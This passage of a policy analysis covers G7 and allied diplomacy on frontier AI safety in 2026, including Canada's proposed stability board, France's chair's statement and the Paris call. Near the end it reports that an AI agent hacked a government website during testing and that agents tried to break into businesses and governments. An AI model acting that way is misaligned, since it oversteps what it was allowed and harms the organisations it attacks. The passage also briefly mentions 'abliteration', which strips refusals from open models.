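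The American programme shares a name with the scheme discussed at Evian but solves a different problem. The Europeans had wanted assurance that Washington would not suddenly cut them off again. An early-access programme does not give them that, even if it admits a few European companies, because the government has published no criteria for joining and no procedure for appealing removal. Washington may have made secret arrangements with some allied agencies, as it often does in intelligence matters, but these would not help a hospital in Lyon or Toronto decide whether to rely on an American model.

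### Canada's idea for a stability board

G7 ministers talked in September, as Macron had said they would. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced on 22 September that he had spoken with his G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board". The board would evaluate AI models before developers released them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the week before that a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

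The G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 members, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the financial crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use it to look for dangers to the world's financial system and agree on recommendations. It has no legal power over its members and leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors.

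If Solomon's board evaluated each new system itself, it would therefore have a harder task than the financial board it is modelled on. It would need access to systems before release, and most leading developers outside China are American, so it would depend on those companies volunteering access and on the US government letting them. A board closer to the financial one would leave testing to national institutes, compare their results and warn its members when something looked dangerous. This would be easier to create, but it would overlap with the international network of testing institutes.

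The Canadian Press reports only Solomon's side of his conversation with the other ministers. His remarks show that Canada wanted an organisation and had raised the idea with the G7, but not that the G7 had agreed to one or that this was the platform Macron had in mind.

Governments were also discussing AI risks outside the G7 that week, after warnings about the danger of AI to humans had caused worldwide alarm. On 18 September Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers, whom The Canadian Press describes as coming from G20 countries. On 21 September Carney signed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which its supporters launched at the UN General Assembly. The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September.

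The United States evidently approached China before the G7 about sharing warnings of AI incidents. On 20 September, two days before Solomon's talks with the G7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel within days, although they left its terms vague. Four weeks later the G7 ministers were still discussing how they might share information about incidents among themselves. The comparison is a little unfair to the G7, because its members had other ways of warning one another, especially between their cybersecurity agencies.

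### The chair's statement of 20 October

France's AI and digital minister hosted an online meeting of G7 digital and technology ministers on 20 October. Every member took part, including the United States, as did the EU and the OECD. They discussed the security of frontier AI and the protection of minors online. France then published a chair's statement on frontier AI security. Akinai describes it in detail from the Japanese government's provisional translation, so English versions of its phrases are approximate.

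France described two groups of risks. One comes from the models themselves, through weak cybersecurity or unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The other comes from people who misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers had already covered misuse and design flaws in May, but loss of control is more serious than an ordinary flaw because people may be unable to correct or stop a system once it goes wrong.

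The ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce these risks at every stage of development, including before putting a model on the market. That put the main idea of the Bletchley testing plans back on the G7's agenda. But the statement covers measures that developers "can" take and provides for voluntary cooperation with them and with independent experts, so it doesn't require developers to change anything.

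On incidents, the statement records that G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding risks and sharing information. France proposed building on existing work, including the network of testing institutes, the international standards bodies, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reporting framework. This is cheaper and quicker than starting again, but it carries over the weaknesses of that work. For example, some frontier developers, such as Meta and xAI, have never reported under the Hiroshima framework.

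The main new idea was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's own work, which is spread over four channels:

- The digital and technology working group belongs to the digital ministers' track.
- The cybersecurity working group consists of national cybersecurity agencies.
- The cyber expert group brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors.
- The Ise-Shima cyber group belongs to the foreign ministers' track.

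If a bank discovered that a new model could break into widely used payment software, it would probably warn its financial supervisor, whose specialists sit in the cyber expert group. Cybersecurity agencies would have to organise the repairs, digital ministries would know whom to call at the developer, and foreign ministries would need to get involved if a hostile state was already using the model. A high-level group could connect these officials quickly. France had this kind of case in mind, since the statement refers to serious, fast-moving developments that affect several sectors.

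According to the translation, the ministers "were able to consider" the group as one of several possible ways to improve coordination. They did not decide to create it. Akinai adds that Japan would first have to settle which of its ministries should take part, because the four channels belong to different ministries. Other governments would presumably have the same problem.

The statement is also the best available evidence of what came of the tasks leaders gave finance officials at Evian. Akinai's account mentions the cyber expert group in a footnote as an existing channel but reports no findings from it. This is only weak evidence that the group did nothing, because finance officials would normally publish through their own track and have good reasons to keep warnings about banks private. The leaders had set no deadline, so it would be difficult to say that anyone had broken a promise.

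France issued this text as a chair's statement, whereas in May the same group of ministers had agreed on a joint declaration. The online meeting may have left too little time to negotiate one, or the United States may have been unwilling to sign. The second explanation fits a detail in the text. Most of the statement describes what the members discussed, but France attributes to its own presidency the point that frontier models cross borders, so that their opportunities and risks are "inherently global". The Trump administration, which had rejected global governance of AI, might well have objected to that phrase. Three weeks later, the Paris call repeated the point almost word for word as the shared view of the governments that signed it.

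Fujii Hisayuki, Japan's internal affairs minister, told the meeting that the Hiroshima process had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered to work with other G7 countries and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing. He also wanted to use the Hiroshima Friends Group to spread G7 values, and to develop safe AI with like-minded and poorer countries.

The ministers made progress more easily on protecting children online, as the leaders had at Evian. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined that part of the meeting. France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks minors face online, and the participants planned further talks on launching it.

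### Canada and Britain work as a pair

A week before the October meeting, Canada and Britain renewed an agreement on AI security that they had first made in May 2024. Two countries can agree on details more easily than seven, and both have a public institute that tests AI models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

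- They will develop compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise practices that follow the other's.
- They will share more information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reports.
- Their experts will regularly compare notes on what frontier models can do, what new risks they pose and how to test them.

The second item shows why some pairs of countries can do more than the G7. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Its members already have secure ways to exchange secrets and are used to trusting one another with them. France, Germany, Italy and Japan do not belong to it. If Britain's institute found a serious weakness in an unreleased model, it could probably tell Canada more easily than France.

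Much of the agreement between Canada and Britain remains tentative. They are "exploring" staff exchanges and joint evaluations, and they announced no money, deadline or number of tests. Like other allies, they depend on access to models that are mostly American. Still, regular exchanges between two working institutes are a more definite result than the G7 ministers' option of a high-level group, and the two governments could agree to them without anyone else's consent.

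### Who signed the Paris call

Macron held a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée, his official residence and office, on Monday 9 November. Around 50 people took part in Paris and by video, including political leaders, researchers and the heads of several AI companies. Among them were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. That evening the Élysée presented the resulting declaration in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

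Bessent took part for the United States, but the country did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Published lists of the other signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an early list of six governments and states that the text remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine.

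| Signatories | Canada's list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| G7 governments | Canada, France | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Other governments | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | The same four and Sierra Leone |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face | The same companies without Sakana AI |
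| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Four of the seven G7 countries had signed by 10 November. Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU had not. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed, so EU membership does not explain why Germany and Italy did not. Nor does a lack of interest among local companies, since Germany's Black Forest Labs and Italy's Domyn both signed.

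Eight of the twelve companies from the Evian lunch appear on the longer list. Google's absence is the most surprising because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the leaders in June for a standards body, though he wanted the United States to lead it.

Britain signed the Paris call and the United States did not, whereas the two had made the same choice at the earlier summits in Paris and New Delhi. The call deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so Britain's decision is consistent with the reason it gave for refusing to sign in 2025. This makes that reason a little easier to believe, although Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, by then.

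### What the signatories promised

The signatories made three broad commitments, on evaluating frontier models, on responsibility for them and on sharing information. The most specific promises are these:

- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.
- They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments.
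- Developers will disclose what their models can do, along with their limits and known risks.
- Developers will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks.

The shutdown promise goes further than most international texts on AI because it covers models that a company has not yet released. An AI system that a developer uses for its own research could cause harm long before any customer sees it. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. If a company has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded.

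The signatories dealt with open-weight models more cautiously. They acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research and safety work. Doing both is a hard technical problem, and they do not propose a solution.

The signatories also committed to independent evaluation by third parties and to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", limited to standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. The compliance clause therefore requires little where a government has set few standards. The three American developers that signed were Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The US president had ruled out mandatory licensing in June and kept his voluntary framework secret. The EU's law on AI gives the clause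 more force for companies that sell in Europe.

Other commitments are qualified. Developers will support outside evaluations "where appropriate" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that already lets outsiders test its models may not have to do anything more. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but do not promise to pass any.

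The language on incidents is similarly cautious. The signatories say they are committed to early warning systems, and they recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones. They speak only of "exploring whether" a new mechanism for this would help. The October statement had similarly left the high-level group open.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits, meaning measured levels of danger at which every developer would have to stop, such as a certain score on a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set their own limits, but the Paris call does not unify them. It also has no deadlines, no secretariat and no penalty for ignoring it.

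The criticism is fair, but the Paris call compares well with earlier texts. The governments and companies that signed it named loss of control and misalignment, meaning a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They also promised to publish results, which others can check later. The leaders at Evian had only given officials topics to discuss, and the New Delhi declaration had not mentioned risk. By those standards, the Paris call is the strongest text on frontier AI to come out of Macron's diplomacy in 2026, and he got it by going ahead without Washington.

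It is also the nearest thing to the platform of democracies Macron announced in June. It covers the same subjects, but one participant, Bahrain, is a monarchy, and the group has so far produced a declaration but no organisation. Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on his three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists as independent public assessments, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers. Bessent may have expressed support at the meeting, but Macron claimed more agreement than the documents show, as he had at Evian.

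### Three meetings in Paris

G7 members signed the Paris call as individual governments, not as a group. The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, the same dates as the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation in which Macron took part, as Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) records. Macron convened his AI meeting separately, as part of an initiative named Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The text of the call mentions the Hiroshima process and the "G7 Evian AI meeting" as groundwork, alongside Seoul and the United Nations.

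The foreign ministers issued their own document, FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026). All seven countries, including the United States, and the EU agreed to it. It begins with long passages on Ukraine and Iran, and it criticises China by name for supplying Russia with weapons, training and components. Washington was therefore still willing to sign detailed joint texts with its allies, even ones that would annoy Beijing, on the same days that it stayed out of the Paris call.

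The declaration also shows how the G7 follows up on its leaders' promises. On Ukraine, the foreign ministers wrote that they had reviewed progress on supplying air defences and other weapons, "as we pledged during the G7 Summit in Évian". The leaders had made no comparable pledge on testing frontier models or on access to them, so the ministers had much less to measure progress against.

Bessent's speech on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, makes the American position harder to interpret. He said he expected to share testing methods with China, and common testing methods were the first thing the signatories of the Paris call had promised to work on. The administration apparently did not object to the subject, but it may have disliked the signatories, the commitments or signing a French text.

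### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. It will set the agenda and decide whether digital ministers meet. Neither the October statement nor the Paris call obliges it to continue the French work on frontier AI. Its recent requests to allies are the only basis for predicting what it will do instead.

In November Washington was asking its partners to expand Pax Silica from an alliance on AI supply chains into a wider pact on economic security, and it wanted them to endorse the change in San Francisco on 15 November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries complained of vague definitions and feared losing the freedom to make their own rules. They also disagreed with the Americans over Trump's preferred term, "superintelligence". If the administration brings the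 same priorities to its G7 summit, the meeting will have more to do with chips, minerals and trade than with testing models.

The last American G7 presidency, in 2020, is a slightly more encouraging precedent. The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI that year once it was sure the new body would not make rules. A similar arrangement in 2027 could allow joint research or warnings about incidents, provided members did not present it as governance.

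Governments that want more than this may turn to the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the heart of the British presidency. After the Paris meeting, London wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Canada's proposed stability board would fit there too, since the G20 created the financial board it is modelled on, which includes China. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, so moving the talks there would not remove an American objection.

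France holds the G7 presidency until the end of December. In May the digital ministers promised to begin talks before then on comparing risk assessments. The high-level group is still only an option, and if France does not set it up in time, the United States will decide whether to convene it.

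## Why coordination stalled: the explanations compared

At Bletchley in 2023, every G7 government agreed to help ensure that frontier models are tested before release and to help share the results. None of the AI texts G7 leaders adopted in 2025 or 2026 mentions such tests. Analysts have offered at least six explanations, and each fits some cases much better than others.

| Case | American position | Kind of text | Treatment of risk | Follow-up |
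|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Declaration by about 60 governments and blocs | AI should be "safe" | Platform for public-interest AI, studies of jobs and the environment |
| Kananaskis G7 summit, June 2025 | Agreed | Joint statement on AI | Nothing on the dangers of frontier models | Energy plan, blueprint for small firms, network of officials |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Agreed | Declaration by 91 countries and organisations | "Potential security aspects" need more study | Optional library of testing tools |
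| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | Agreed | Joint declaration | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological and radiological misuse | Talks on comparing risk assessments |
| Evian G7 summit, June 2026 | Agreed | One paragraph in a joint statement on growth | General mention of risks, mainly to finance and cybersecurity | Discussions among finance officials and cybersecurity agencies |
| G7 digital ministers, October 2026 | Took part | Chair's statement | The same kinds of misuse, plus loss of control | Option of a high-level group |
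| Paris call, November 2026 | Took part but did not sign | Declaration by nine governments and several companies, outside the G7 | Misuse, misalignment and loss of control | Plans for a common evaluation framework and a public repository |

None of these texts legally obliges a developer to do anything. The only deadline on frontier risk, in the May 2026 declaration, was for starting talks. Governments set themselves more definite tasks on AI adoption and finished several on time.

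The cases differ most in how they treat risk. Only the October chair's statement, which did not require American consent, and the Paris call, which the United States did not agree to, mention loss of control. Digital ministers also wrote more about risk than leaders did, even in a text that the United States approved.

### American opposition to international rules

Kratsios put this position most plainly in New Delhi, where he rejected global governance of AI. Just before Evian, Mark Scott wrote that Washington had made clear that it opposed multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage. He recalled that G7 summits two years earlier had produced "relatively hard commitments" on the harms of generative AI, and expected any language on governance to be weaker this time. "Relatively hard" overstates the earlier commitments, which were also voluntary, but Scott was right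 that the language would be weaker.

If American opposition were the main reason coordination stalled, the texts the United States signed would be weaker than those it did not. The Paris call fits this pattern best, because nine governments wrote about loss of control and shutdown mechanisms in a text the United States did not sign.

The Paris declaration of February 2025 is the hardest case to explain by US opposition alone. The United States refused to sign, yet the other governments still wrote almost nothing about frontier risk. French drafters may have softened the text in the hope that the United States would sign. But other governments also had reservations about strict limits. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that only 26 of 60 countries supported a separate statement at the summit on restricting fully autonomous military systems.

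The administration also seems to object less to safety promises than to rules that other countries help write. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that at the end of September 2026, technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" their AI development after a White House meeting. Such an accord leaves enforcement to the companies and needs no foreign government's agreement.

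### Fear of losing to China

According to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, Vance said in Paris that the United States was disinclined to cooperate with China, which had signed the declaration. In a letter to administration officials, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called AI policy "particularly difficult" because of a "dual mandate" to win the race against China while dealing with critical security challenges, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

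A government with this fear would avoid promises that might slow its own companies, especially in a text that its rival has signed and might ignore. It would willingly work with allies on anything that slows the rival. The American refusal in Paris fits the first prediction, and Pax Silica, the alliance on AI supply chains, fits the second.

New Delhi is the hardest case for this explanation because the United States and China endorsed the same declaration. Earlier signatures show no clear pattern either. Both countries signed at Bletchley. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that China then declined to sign the Seoul declaration but signed the next one in Paris. The rivalry did not ease between Paris and New Delhi. The United States probably signed in New Delhi because the text was much more agreeable to it than the Paris text had been.

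The order against Anthropic is also hard to explain by rivalry with China. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would hardly have forced its own country's newest models offline for 19 days. The rivalry can also be an argument for cooperation. Kirton thought American companies could not win the race without help from "trusted G7 friends". Fear of China better explains why the allies worked together on chips and minerals than why they did so little on frontier risk.

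### The turn towards growth

Like the United States, the EU lost enthusiasm for regulation. Just after the Paris summit, it withdrew its plans for a directive on AI liability. It also began simplifying its AI Act. CEPA's *From AI to digital tax, Europe and US clash on tech* attributes the simplification partly to a wish to appease the Americans and partly to concern about Europe's competitiveness. By August 2026, according to Brookings, the EU had postponed the act's obligations for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, by 16 months. Developers of the most powerful models still have to test them.

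*Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the consultancy DGA Group, describes "economic nationalism" on both sides in Paris, in Macron's promotion of France as an AI leader and in Vance's attack on European regulation. French officials had earlier wanted more ambitious international rules. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, had called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a world AI organisation that would define binding standards. The signatories in Paris launched a platform for public-interest AI but did not create such an organisation.

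This explanation predicts weak language on risk even where Washington has no say, so it accounts for the Paris declaration better than American opposition does. It also fits Kananaskis, where Canada set the agenda and chose to focus on adoption. The British government was still presenting the G7's work in similar terms in May 2026. In the headline of *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026), it also promised "safe AI growth that delivers for all", although the ministers had just agreed on a list of ways AI can be misused.

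The Paris call is the main evidence that the pursuit of growth does not by itself explain why the G7 leaders wrote so little about risk at Evian. France, Canada and Britain signed this text on loss of control without giving up their plans for growth. Less than four weeks later, Macron called for faster AI investment to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Governments can evidently want more AI and more safety testing at once.

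This explanation overlaps somewhat with the first. If the EU relaxed its rules partly to please Washington, as CEPA thinks, then American opposition caused some of Europe's turn towards growth.

### Distrust of American control

Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) during the Evian summit that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the order against Anthropic. He thought Washington was "inaugurating an era" of using American AI as a weapon against traditional allies. Mensch, of Mistral, similarly distrusted standards written by American companies.

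Al Majalla compares the American approach to AI models with earlier controls on advanced chips. In both cases, a total ban protects the technology temporarily but pushes allies to look for alternatives, and full openness risks letting it reach people Washington does not trust. Washington therefore decides who gets access and on what terms, which allies dislike.

If distrust stalled coordination, allies should be slow to join anything the United States leads and keener to build their own models. They should also cooperate without Washington. The best example is the lunch at Evian, where most people wanted common standards, but the American executives wanted the United States to lead and Macron wanted democracies to write the standards together. The leaders signed nothing on the subject.

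Distrust cannot have started the stall, because the leaders had already left frontier risk out of their Kananaskis statement a year before the order, when they had no comparable dispute over access. Distrust made some forms of cooperation harder in 2026, but it did not keep Germany and the EU from joining Pax Silica two weeks after the order.

### A voluntary group with a new agenda each year

A G7 presidency lasts a year, and the next host can drop its predecessor's projects. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written before the Paris summit but published in 2026, describes a similar weakness in the summits that began at Bletchley, warning that rival forums could draw political attention away and that the series could lose focus. It recommends changes to how governments choose hosts and participants, set agendas, organise a secretariat and decide how often to meet.

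At least one important task lapsed as the summits moved between hosts. In Seoul, governments agreed to define risk thresholds and decide how to respond when a model crossed one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls the summits a natural venue for that work but notes that governments use them to promote their own priorities. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration set any thresholds.

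The clearest example within the G7 is the high-level group that ministers considered in October 2026. The United States will be free to drop it in 2027.

The lack of binding commitments cannot explain why coordination stalled, because the earlier agreements were not binding either. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the Bletchley declaration, the companies' promises in Seoul and the Paris declaration together as "voluntary outcomes". Governments were as free to ignore the strong texts as the weak ones. The G7 also had no more power over its members in 2023, when it wrote the Hiroshima code, than it had at Evian.

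Kananaskis also counts against this explanation, because officials from the same informal group delivered an energy plan two months early. The Hiroshima reporting framework has continued under the Canadian and French presidencies, probably because the OECD runs it and no host has to revive it. Akinai adds that reusing such bodies has a political advantage, because creating a new organisation would reopen the contest over who designs and leads it. Brookings favours enforceable standards instead, but these would first need governments' support.

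### Wars and trade disputes

The leaders at Evian also had wars in Iran and Ukraine to discuss. Bitter calculates that the digital share of the G7's commitments fell there after years of growth, and attributes this largely to the high total number of commitments and the prominence of geopolitical crises and economic problems. This explanation fits Evian well, since the leaders' texts contained only about 100 words on frontier AI.

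Competing crises do not explain the stall well at Kananaskis. The war between Israel and Iran sent Trump home early, and the leaders could not agree on Ukraine, yet they wrote their longest statement on AI. A shortage of time does not explain the choice of subject either. At Evian the leaders spent about two hours with the heads of AI companies and included detailed requests about children and chatbots in their texts.

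Trade disputes probably hindered coordination more by putting pressure on governments than by distracting them. Early in the dispute over the EU's digital rules, CEPA wrote that Brussels risked losing credibility as a regulator if it conceded too much and facing American tariffs if it conceded too little. A government in that position has a reason to avoid a new argument over AI, even if its leaders have time for one.

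American opposition seems to best explain why coordination stalled in 2026, when several allies were prepared to write about loss of control over AI and the United States would not sign. The turn towards growth explains more of the stall in 2025, when few governments were pressing for such language. Both could stall coordination because no G7 rule prevents a new host from abandoning the old agenda.

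### The case that cooperation moved elsewhere

Some close observers of the G7 do not think cooperation stalled. Nancy Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, describes Kananaskis as a significant step and sees the group's digital policy becoming "more operational, inclusive and security-conscious". Participants in the July Brookings discussion listed several recent gains, including the first European technical standard to support the AI Act, a G7 initiative on open-source AI and shared principles on the risks of generative AI to minors. They also thought international forums were converging on a common list of dangers.

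The evidence is particularly good on cybersecurity. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) published a statement that September on the risks and opportunities of AI for financial firms. It covered AI agents as well as generative AI and came out seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

In mid-May 2026, the G7's cybersecurity agencies published a list of the minimum information that a "software bill of materials" for an AI system should contain. Such a document lists the system's components, much as a food label lists ingredients. If researchers find a flaw in one component, a bank with a complete list can quickly check whether its systems contain it. Germany and Italy led the negotiations, according to a G7 (2026) statement. The statement attributes the work to Canada's presidency, so officials did much of it in a year when the leaders hardly mentioned risk.

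Testing before release also expanded in the United States. In May 2026 the renamed American institute announced agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This seriously challenges the idea that coordination stalled, because such tests were central to the Bletchley plan and were spreading under an administration that disliked the word "safety".

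The new agreements do not give allied governments the institute's test results. Brookings also found it unclear whether the government's early access under Trump's June executive order would connect to those tests. The order gives NIST, the institute's parent agency, only a consultative role.

The G7's technical work has a similar limit. A list of components can help a hospital find a known flaw, but it cannot show whether a new model can invent an attack or escape its developer's control. Cooperation continued, and in places grew, where members already wanted the same thing and had few secrets to give away. The optimists also expected more from the leaders than they got. Before Evian, Nancy Scott wrote that the summit would probably focus on improving AI safety and "establishing strong international governance", but the leaders' texts did neither.

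### Separating the shocks of 2026

Politico reported from Evian that the dispute over Anthropic could give a "new boost" to efforts to keep AI in check. Kirton argued more broadly that two shocks, the release of Mythos and the American order, had forced leaders to think again.

The effects of Mythos and the order are hard to separate because the two came two months apart and Mythos helped to cause the order. Officials acted against Anthropic's models because of what they could do in a cyberattack. But the two events gave governments different problems. Mythos showed how easily an attacker might get into banks, ministries and power grids, and the natural response was to share warnings and improve testing. The order showed that Washington could cut off its allies, who therefore wanted either guaranteed access or models of their own.

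The order against Anthropic came too late to have caused the American institute's three new testing agreements, Trump's executive order of 2 June, the digital ministers' declaration or France's invitations to the company heads. All of these came after Mythos.

Mythos may not have caused all of these developments. The cyber expert group had been working on AI since at least 2025, and France had favoured meetings between leaders and technology executives since the Paris summit. But the Evian paragraph on frontier models emphasises banks and cybersecurity, which closely fits the alarm over Mythos. It does not mention access, the subject of the order.

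The order itself had smaller, mixed effects. It led to the idea of a trusted partners scheme, which no allied government is known to have joined, but it also strengthened the case for spending on independent models.

By the autumn, governments were also worried about rogue AI agents. In late September OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing, according to the Euronews report on the White House accord. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) links the Paris call to growing concern about agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to break into businesses and governments. When Canada proposed its technology stability board that month, The Canadian Press also mentioned the alarm of "recent weeks".

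The contents of the Paris call support this later explanation. The developers promised to be able to shut down models even during training and internal use, which addresses the danger of an agent escaping from a test. The call does not deal with access to American models, apart from a wish that AI be "widely available to all". The version published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists "verification" as an urgent priority, but the equivalent sentence in the Canadian Prime Minister's version does not include the word. The signatories cited the Evian meeting as groundwork, so the events of June may have helped indirectly, but the order was at most a minor cause.

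Kirton's argument depends on leaders sharing the same fears. Both Mythos and the rogue agents worried Washington and its allies. The order could not unite them in the same way because one member had imposed it and the others had lost access. Governments acted separately even in response to the shared alarm in September. The White House obtained promises from companies and agreed on a warning channel with Beijing, Canada took its idea for a board to the G7, and France gathered signatures for a declaration that the United States did not sign.
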